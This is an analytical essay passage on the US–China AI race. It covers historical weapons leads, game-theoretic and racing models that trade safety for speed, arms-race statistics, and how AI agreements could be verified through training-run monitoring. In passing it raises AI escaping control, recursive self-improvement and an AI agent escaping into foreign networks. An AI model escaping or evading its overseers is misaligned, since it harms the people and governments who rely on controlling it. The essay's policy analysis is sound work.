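The offset may have strengthened the argument for change in Moscow, but the case that it did much more is weak. Its supporters sometimes claim that it helped to end the Cold War by convincing Soviet leaders that they could not keep up. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, did warn publicly in 1984 that new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear ones in effect, and he wanted Soviet industry to respond. But the leadership removed him that year, which suggests that it did not share his alarm. By the time the weapons proved themselves in Iraq, the Berlin Wall had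 been open for over a year and Germany had reunited, so any influence on Mikhail Gorbachev must have come from fear of what the weapons might do. He also had other pressing reasons for reform, including a stagnant economy and a failing war in Afghanistan.

### Hard to think of or hard to make

| Case | Leader | Rival's match | Lead | Rival's main difficulty | What the leader gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
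| Dreadnoughts | 1906 | 1908 | 2 years | Paying for as many ships | Little from being first; command of the sea from outbuilding |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | Uranium and industry | Possibly deterrence; a lead in numbers that lasted longer |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1955 | 3 years | Finding the design | Very little |
| MIRVs on land | 1970 | 1974–75 | 4–5 years | Small warheads and accurate guidance | More warheads at first, then a new threat to its own silos |
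| Stealth aircraft | 1983 | 2017 | 34 years | Manufacture and integration | Quick victories over weaker armies |

The dates mix tests, launches and first deployments, so differences of a year or two aren't meaningful, but the gap between stealth and the other technologies is too large to be explained by this. Leads seem to last when a weapon is hard to make, and to fade when the main obstacle is knowing that it works. The hydrogen bomb is the best example of a lead that faded, because the Soviet Union already had the materials, factories and bombers and mainly lacked the idea.

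The atomic bomb was extremely hard to make, yet the American monopoly on it lasted only four years. Stalin's willingness to spend whatever it took explains part of this, but the Soviet Union also spent heavily on fighter aircraft for decades without matching American stealth. Another reason may be that a follower doesn't have to equal the leader in every kind of weapon. Even a crude atomic bomb destroys a city, whereas a crude stealth aircraft gets shot down.

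New weapons can also hurt the country that introduces them. *Dreadnought* reduced the value of older battleships, and Britain had the most of them. MIRVs endangered missiles in silos, which the United States had thought safe. A country with a large stock of expensive equipment has more to lose from a cheap invention than a rival without such a stock. The United States, with its carriers and crewed fighters, therefore has reason to be careful about which kinds of military AI it pioneers.

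Five cases are weak evidence, and these five are not a random sample. They are famous, usually because the weapon worked and a great power either copied it or conspicuously failed to. Lin's examples include American projects that never produced a lead. The navy spent 15 years and about $500 million on an electromagnetic gun before cancelling it in 2021, and the army's first working missile-defence site closed within months of opening in 1975. A fair sample would include many more such projects, which would make the average return on trying to get ahead look worse. It would also include weapons that most countries never tried to copy, which would make the average lead look longer.

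With those cautions, AI models resemble the hydrogen bomb more than the stealth fighter. DeepSeek, like the Soviet designers, had most of what it needed and may have gained a good deal from learning which approach worked. Advanced chips are more like stealth. The lag in public AI models is a few months, shorter than any lead in the table and far shorter than the decade Groves thought he had. But whether a model has to match the best or only be good enough for its purpose may matter more than the length of the lag. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is dangerous even if a better one exists, whereas one that flies a fighter has to beat the opposing aircraft.

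Each Soviet warhead needed its own uranium or plutonium, so the Soviet Union still had years of production ahead of it after its first nuclear test in 1949. That delay protected the United States for much of the 1950s. Unless chips stay scarce, the delay between a rival's first success and large-scale use could be much shorter for AI, because copying a model a thousand times costs almost nothing.

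The other difference, which could favour the leader, is that AI systems might help design their successors, as Britain's first dreadnought could not. If such recursive self-improvement takes hold, a lead in AI could grow in a way that none of these leads did, and history would be a poor guide to how long it would last.

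## Whether racing raises the risk of war and accidents

A race can end badly even for the country that is ahead, because it can lead to a war that neither government wanted or push both governments to deploy systems before they are safe. Both dangers depend partly on what each government would do if it could count on the other to hold back.

### Two games

Game theorists describe this choice with payoff tables. In the two tables below, the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers in each cell rank the outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), first for the United States and then for China.

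In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country would most like to race while the other holds back:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help if the game is played only once, because each country gains by breaking its promise whatever it expects the other to do.

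In a *stag hunt*, each country likes mutual restraint best. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the United States does worse by racing if China holds back (3 instead of 4), so restraint is stable once both countries practise it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stops alone gets its worst outcome. The choice therefore depends on how much each country trusts the other to hold back. If one treats the ranks as amounts, the United States should hold back when it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that China will. If stopping alone were much worse, say −5 instead of 1, it would need to be almost 88 percent sure.

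In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the first table, which they attribute to people who want to race to artificial general intelligence. They argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it increases the risk of disaster and makes the rival more likely to race. A government that believes this values winning alone less than mutual restraint, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Much of the dispute over racing is about which table is right.

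### Attack, defence and motives

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that countries that want only security are more likely to avoid an arms race when defence is easier than attack. Each can then protect itself without matching everything its neighbour builds. It also helps if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a country can then arm to protect itself without alarming others.

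| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look the same** | Most dangerous: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack | Some mutual fear, but countries can usually be safe at the same time |
| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful countries can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors have the advantage | Safest |

Military AI mostly belongs in the top row, with exceptions such as a gun that shoots down drones. A model that finds software flaws for its owner to repair can also find them in an enemy's network, and nobody outside the data centre can tell how it is being used. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that even military and civilian AI are often functionally identical.

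Whether attack or defence is easier varies by weapon. Small drones have so far mostly helped defenders on the ground in Ukraine, since troops who gather for an attack are easy to spot and hit. The most worrying possibility is an attack on a country's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. Even if Fearon is right that such an attack could never be reliable, a government that feared one might fire early in a crisis. The paper also points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win.

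Smaller wars may settle some of this uncertainty. There were 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up the military AI competition by showing what works in battle. They say that whether this competition then makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. Smaller wars could also calm planners who would otherwise have prepared for the worst.

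Jervis's conditions apply to countries that want only to be safe. Charles Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), distinguishes arms races that are a country's best option from those that are mistakes. Racing can be the right choice against a greedy rival, one that would expand even if it felt perfectly secure. Holding back would not reassure such a rival, because it isn't acting out of fear, and would make conquest easier.

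Governments cannot observe each other's motives. China's desire to control Taiwan looks greedy to Washington, while Beijing describes it as defending its own territory. Glaser's argument justifies arming to stop an invasion of Taiwan better than it justifies seeking dominance over China, because dominance would threaten Beijing whether or not it was greedy.

### The statistical record

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, used 99 serious disputes between major powers to test whether arms races make war more likely. For each dispute, he multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in military spending, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

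Critics soon found problems with these figures. Weede (1980), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, objected that Wallace had split multi-country wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars were counted many times. One of the pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was already in its sixth year. The multiplication was also unreliable because a very fast build-up by one country could produce a high score even if the other was barely arming.

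Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, corrected Wallace's coding and found no clear relationship between arms races and escalation to war. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined different measures of arms races with different sets of disputes. In every combination, disputes after an arms race were more likely to become wars, though by much less than Wallace had reported. Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, a blog post for students, reproduces the earlier counts and adds a new test on 2,324 confrontations between rivals, but he warns that his measure of build-ups is provisional.

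| Study | Became wars after a build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference in Diehl's counts could easily be due to chance, while a difference as large as the one in Sample's counts would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. In the three later studies, roughly three-quarters or more of the disputes that followed a build-up ended without war.

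Even a solid correlation doesn't show that arms races cause wars, because hostility could cause both. In the made-up example below, racing has no effect at all:

| Rivals | Wars after a race | Wars without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 12 of 40 disputes (30%) | 3 of 10 disputes (30%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 disputes (5%) | 9 of 180 disputes (5%) |
| All | 13 of 60 disputes (22%) | 12 of 190 disputes (6%) |

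The bottom row resembles Sample's result only because bitter rivals both race more and fight more. Causation can also run the other way, when a government arms because it expects a war. Eritrea and Ethiopia fought from 1998, and Miller thinks their build-up arguably began in 1996. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that researchers needed to determine whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

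Counting disputes also leaves out those that arms races deterred. If a race deters nine disputes and the tenth becomes a war, a list of disputes shows only one race and one war. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. This is good evidence against the idea that racing usually keeps the peace, but weaker evidence that racing causes war, since greater hostility between some rivals could lead to both.

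None of this applies easily to the United States and China. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that Sample found no such link for races that involved nuclear build-ups or for those between bitter rivals. A race between the United States and China may well fit both descriptions.

Military spending is also a poor measure of races to invent better weapons. In *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), Samuel Huntington thought these races less likely to end in war than races to build more weapons. In a race for numbers, both countries spend more every year until one of them gives up or fights. A new kind of weapon restarts the competition, and since the other side usually matches it soon, neither gets far enough ahead to be sure of winning.

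If Huntington was right, rapid copying makes war over AI less likely. But the competition is partly about numbers, since both countries are building drones and data centres. His argument would also fail if AI that improves itself let one country get far ahead. And he was writing about deliberate war rather than accidents, which the first machine of a new kind is much more likely to cause than another battleship of a familiar design.

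### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model of how competition leads developers to take risks. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
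4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is their enmity, from 0 to 1. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

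The risks below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% |

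The patterns matter more than the exact figures, which aren't forecasts. Nobody knows μ or e for real developers, and the assumption that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster is extreme. Extra teams usually add risk, partly because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about how safe its own AI would be. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters far more than caution. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

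More surprisingly, the risk in these examples is higher when teams know each other's progress. Two teams that know they are close also know that cutting corners could decide the race. AI companies are nearly in this situation because public benchmarks show roughly where each one stands. The model also supports Anthropic's claim that a narrow lead is bad for safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed one assumption. In their version luck matters, so the state with the higher score only has a better chance of winning. A number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much better:

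chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score)).

When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of both states' skill is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because a state that learns it is far ahead or far behind gains little by cutting corners. The paper also finds that risk usually rises with decisiveness.

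Their historical cases fit this, though they were chosen as illustrations. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only four, but it still built more than a thousand by 1965. Better information might have prevented some of that buildup.

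The country that is behind can also be the more dangerous one. In a model by Stafford and co-authors, as described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wide gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, found a similar result, judging by its title. If this holds for governments, tighter chip controls could make American developers more careful and Chinese ones less so. The lagging side's carelessness would matter little if only the winner could cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, but several companies in both countries already deploy powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take even less care when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit.

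Companies have already shown some of this behaviour. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, wrote in the RAND volume in 2025 that outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He thinks better testing explains part of the change and competition the rest. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. But a company in a close race doesn't always cut corners. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model while its rivals carried on.

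### When self-interest favours stopping

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that, when enmity is at its highest, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allowed it to be much worse in their model of a moratorium on superintelligence, and worked out how bad a disaster must be before a country prefers to pause. If its rival is also pausing, a country should pause when

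C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1.

C is the harm from losing control of the AI, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The risk of disaster when a country races is 1 − s, assumed to be 15 percent. B is how much racing improves a country's chances against a rival that pauses. A pause in this model delays the contest without ending it, so P is the chance that the rival would still finish first if both paused.

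With two equal countries, a winner who takes everything and the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty, both countries race if C is below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each should pause only if the other does. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to 0.8, so mutual restraint is easier to sustain when the loser has less to fear.

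The threshold of 1.6 depends heavily on the assumed 15 percent risk of disaster. At that risk, the condition looks easy to meet, because human extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a government thought it could get the same extra speed with only a 1 percent risk, its threshold would rise to about 38. An official who doubts that AI could escape control has no reason in this model to stop.

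A large lead makes a shared pause harder. Suppose the United States is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries pause. It should then pause if China does, however mild the disaster, but China's threshold for pausing rises to 3.6 because pausing would mean almost certain defeat. So the large lead that Anthropic thinks would help talks could also make China less willing to pause, unless Washington offers something that makes losing less harmful to China.

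Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any moment. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and two firms that are equally safe never settle into a lasting slowdown. Higher risk, faster progress in safety research and more patience all favour slowing down, but a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that ignorance reduced risk. Ignorance can lead developers to race less hard when they have no way of cooperating, but developers trying to slow down together need to see whether the other has sped up.

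### Whether China is racing

China is plainly trying to spread AI through its economy and armed forces, but whether it is also trying to build superintelligence first, in order to dominate the United States, is disputed. Rendall and his co-authors see no clear sign of this in China's public statements or actions. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip sales. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese companies also give away most of their best models, which would be an odd policy if the government expected those models to bring it world dominance.

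Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, not a government programme, but most of the American race also consists of companies' plans, so Alibaba's ambitions should count as racing if OpenAI's do. A secret state project might also leave no public trace, and the CIA's failure to foresee the date of Stalin's bomb is a warning against assuming that no such project exists. The public evidence therefore shows that Chinese companies are competing hard, but not that the state has joined a race for superintelligence.

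Rendall and his co-authors fear that talk of a race could create one, because China may feel compelled to compete if it believes America is racing. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and his co-authors think some people who promote the idea of a race probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

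The fear that talk can start a race makes sense if the countries are in a stag hunt, where a government that becomes convinced its rival won't hold back should stop holding back too. Khrushchev's boasts had this kind of effect on American missile production. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk changes nothing, because each country does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. But Beijing also sees American chip controls and drone budgets, which cost more than speeches and so are better evidence of what Washington intends. Softer language probably wouldn't reassure anyone if these policies stayed the same.

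### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that the greatest danger comes before artificial general intelligence arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals can do (Kreps and colleagues). She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open transition would shorten the dangerous period. Afterwards, AI might help governments foresee how a blockade or sanctions could escalate, and so avoid misreading each other.

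Her argument about time is sound if the risk per year stays the same. A 2 percent yearly chance of a disastrous miscalculation adds up to 33 percent over 20 years and only about 10 percent over five. But if the faster race raised the yearly risk to about 7.8 percent, the five-year total would also be 33 percent. Brundage, who thinks speed is the main danger, would expect at least some increase. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as many researchers now expect, there is less of the uncertain period for racing to shorten.

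The uncertainty might not end when the technology arrived. Governments would still not know how a rival planned to use it, and a country that had just fallen behind might be more frightened than before.

The case for openness is stronger than the case for speed. Kreps suggests that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, the amount of computing power in use and data centres' electricity consumption, without seeing the models. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' results, knowing rivals' progress reduces the risk of disaster as long as a small lead doesn't decide the race. Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The more decisive governments expect a lead to be, the more reason they have to hide their progress, so racing for dominance would undermine the openness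 that Kreps relies on to make speed safe.

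## Whether Washington and Beijing could keep an agreement

The openness Kreps has in mind doesn't limit anything by itself. To keep to a limit, each government needs *verification*, a way of checking that the other is keeping to it too. This is difficult for the same reason that a lead in AI leaks, which is that a trained model is a file and easy to copy. A government that had promised to delete a dangerous model could keep a copy on a disk the size of a wallet, and no inspector could search a whole country for it. Franck and colleagues hoped that an agency could account for every pound of uranium, which is possible in principle because uranium moved to a secret store would be missing from somewhere else. The same accounting wouldn't reveal a secret copy of a model, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

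Training a model is much harder to hide, since it takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of work. An agreement is therefore more likely to control which models countries build next than to take away those they already have.

Fast copying leaves little time to negotiate. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, noted that open-source equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is now about three months behind the leading models. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took two and a half years. If negotiators waited for a dangerous capability to appear before discussing it, they would almost certainly be too late to contain it.

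### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, when both could keep the same balance of power for less money. They blame the inspections that an agreement would require. To be sure its rival isn't cheating, a state has to look closely at the rival's factories and bases, but this transparency may also "reveal vulnerabilities that could be exploited" in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without endangering the inspected country.

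Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one case. Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because it feared for its own security. The fear was reasonable, because American intelligence did use the inspections to learn about the regime.

A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows why the stakes matter. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, loses L if inspectors catch it, and faces a probability p of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

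p ≥ G ÷ (G + L).

If a country gains 1 by cheating and loses 3 if caught, inspectors need a 25 percent chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the gain rises to 27, because cheating would bring a nearly decisive advantage, they need a 90 percent chance, which requires them to see far more. So an agreement is hardest to verify for the kind of AI that people on both sides of the debate most want to control or to have first.

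Inspections under an AI agreement could themselves spread the technology, which was not a problem with missiles. Inspectors could not build a missile just from looking at one, but studying how a company trains its best model may teach them enough to save a rival months of work. The leader has more to lose from this than the follower.

Lamberth and Scharre treat verification as one condition among several. In their account, states must first want a limit, which depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Chemical weapons cause far less suffering than nuclear ones, yet most of the world has given them up, while no nuclear power has signed a ban on its own arsenal. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to nuclear weapons being much more useful to their owners. The limit must also be clear, within each state's power to obey, open to checking,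 and dependent on as few countries as possible. They think states keep to a limit more because they fear retaliation in kind than because it is legally binding.

Their best example of a limit that a state was unable to obey comes from 1940. Britain and Germany had both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and within weeks neither country was holding back. A malfunctioning AI system could break an agreement in the same way, without anyone deciding to cheat.

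On these tests, a limit on military AI between two countries benefits from having so few parties, but AI's military value counts against it. So does the lack of clarity, because nobody has a precise definition of AI. A loose definition can be worse than none. For example, before the First World War the great powers had banned poison gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany did not technically violate the ban when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

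### What earlier rivals could check

In 1946, atomic planners faced a dual-use problem because the same plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors watching national plants would have had to judge what each government intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed that an international agency own and run the dangerous stages of production. A country caught with its own enrichment plant would then have broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

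Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations in June 1946, adding a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and Stalin, who was building his own, did not want foreigners moving freely around his country. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The planners' solution to dual use was sound in theory, but it required more trust than a treaty with inspectors would have. The disagreement over who should move first would arise again in any AI agreement that required the leading country to stop.

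The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 succeeded without inspectors. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped dozens of large warships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building battleships for ten years. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal battleship fleets and Japan a fleet three-fifths as large. Countries could detect a new battleship without inspectors because it took years to build in a large shipyard that attachés and spies could watch.

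The size of warships was harder to check than their number. The Washington Naval Treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, and several navies quietly exceeded the cap. Britain learned that Italy's *Gorizia* was too heavy only when the ship needed a dry dock at Gibraltar in 1936. Navies also competed in areas the treaty did not limit, which at first included the total number of cruisers. In the 1930s Japan built submarine tenders, which were permitted, that its navy could later convert into aircraft carriers, which were restricted. A data centre needs even less conversion, since chips that serve customers can be training a military model within a week.

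The naval treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted the three-fifths ratio, not because of cheating, so better verification would not have saved it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits two years later, which gave the other navies time to plan. If China grew stronger, it would resent any fixed ratio between American and Chinese AI in the same way.

The first SALT agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, both signed in 1972, relied on satellites for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them. This largely avoided Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the satellites were already in orbit and the treaties revealed little that was new. But the negotiators could only limit things that satellites could photograph. The SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of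 warheads on each missile, so the multiple-warhead competition continued.

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it carried. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments mostly kept to its limits until 1986. The rule is a useful precedent for AI because both sides could check how a missile type had been tested, even though they could not check how many warheads each missile carried.

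Satellites also caught the most important violation, a huge radar found under construction in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, because one further inland could help guide a missile defence. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. The case that it broke the treaty was still strong, because the rule concerned location as well as purpose, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States openly withdrew to build missile defences.

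The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, is the worst precedent. It bans germs and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory's legality depends on its owners' intentions. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, signed it, and then expanded its own weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

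Satellites could photograph the Soviet institutes, but not what was growing in their fermenters. When British and American experts visited four of the institutes in 1991, the staff hid what they could and lied about the rest. Lamberth and Scharre count the biological weapons ban among the successes, which is fair in that hardly anyone has used the weapons, but hard to defend as a claim that the parties obeyed. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets, which is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

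Satellites can find large AI data centres, as they can missile silos, and estimate their power supply. But they cannot show what the chips are doing, just as they cannot show what a fermenter is making.

### Which limits on AI someone could check

| Limit | What a rival could observe | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Data centres, power use, chip sales, records stored on chips | Undeclared chips, many small sites, more efficient methods |
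| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | A secret change to software or procedures |
| Conduct of uncrewed ships and aircraft | How they behave near other forces | A software update before a war |
| Reporting of incidents | Incidents with effects abroad | Silence |

Limiting large training runs is the most practical way to restrict dangerous new models. A run on 100,000 advanced chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with servers and cooling, uses about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide. A thousand chips use only 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary office block, but they would need about 25 years to do a job that takes the large site 90 days. A country could cheat by linking many small sites, but training would be somewhat slower, and each extra site would add people who might reveal the violation.

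To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would need access to some of their records. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip regularly stores a short digital fingerprint of the model it is working on. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run and declares the run to the inspectors.
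3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run each fingerprint came from, and the inspectors repeat small parts of that run to check.

Random checks are powerful when the cheat has to use many chips. If a share f of the declared chips took part in a secret run and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

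If 1 percent of a country's chips took part in a banned training run, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. An inspector who comes once a year on a random date has only a one-in-four chance of arriving during a three-month run, but could still find its stored fingerprints afterwards. The method fails for chips that the inspectors don't know about.

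Better methods would also make a fixed limit on computing power less effective over time. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that pace, a model that needed 16 times the permitted computing power when the limit was set would fall within it three years later. The parties would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

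A limit on training also would not stop either side from using the models it already had. Lamberth and Scharre recommend controlling computing power at the training stage because running a finished model takes much less. That is still true of a single copy, but reasoning models now use a lot of computing power when they run, and an army might run thousands of copies.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is at the other extreme. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably couldn't observe AI's role in nuclear command. The Soviet Union, for example, built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack if its leaders were dead. It entered service in the 1980s but became publicly known only after the Cold War. But leaders have little to gain by breaking this promise, since few would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without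 them. In the formula above, G is small, so even a slight chance of discovery might be enough to deter cheating. The greater danger is that AI influences the decision earlier, by misreading a radar signal or recommending an attack to a president with ten minutes to choose, while a human formally remains in control.

Each side can check whether the other follows rules of conduct without inspecting its machines. Lamberth and Scharre suggest an agreement on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the American and Soviet navies made in 1972. Each navy could watch what the other's ships did, however they were programmed. But a government could change its ships' behaviour overnight by updating the software.

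Incident reports need the least checking, but they depend on the government that had the accident to disclose it. A country whose AI agent has escaped into foreign networks has a reason to report the escape before the victim retaliates. But a country whose agent has caused damage only at home may prefer to say nothing, and its rival then misses the warning it most needs about a model it will soon have too.

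### How ready the tools are

Several groups published plans for verification in 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report on large-scale AI, Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The approaches are largely independent, so a state that cheated would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually verify rules with these approaches, but warned that many of the devices had not yet been built or properly tested against attacks.

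The most restrictive plan came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to keep any cluster of more than about 16 advanced chips at a monitored site. Sixteen H100 chips at typical efficiency would need about five years to reach that ceiling, so MIRI can ignore smaller clusters, which would make compliance comparatively easy to check. But it would be very hard to get anyone to sign the treaty, because GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times the ceiling to train.

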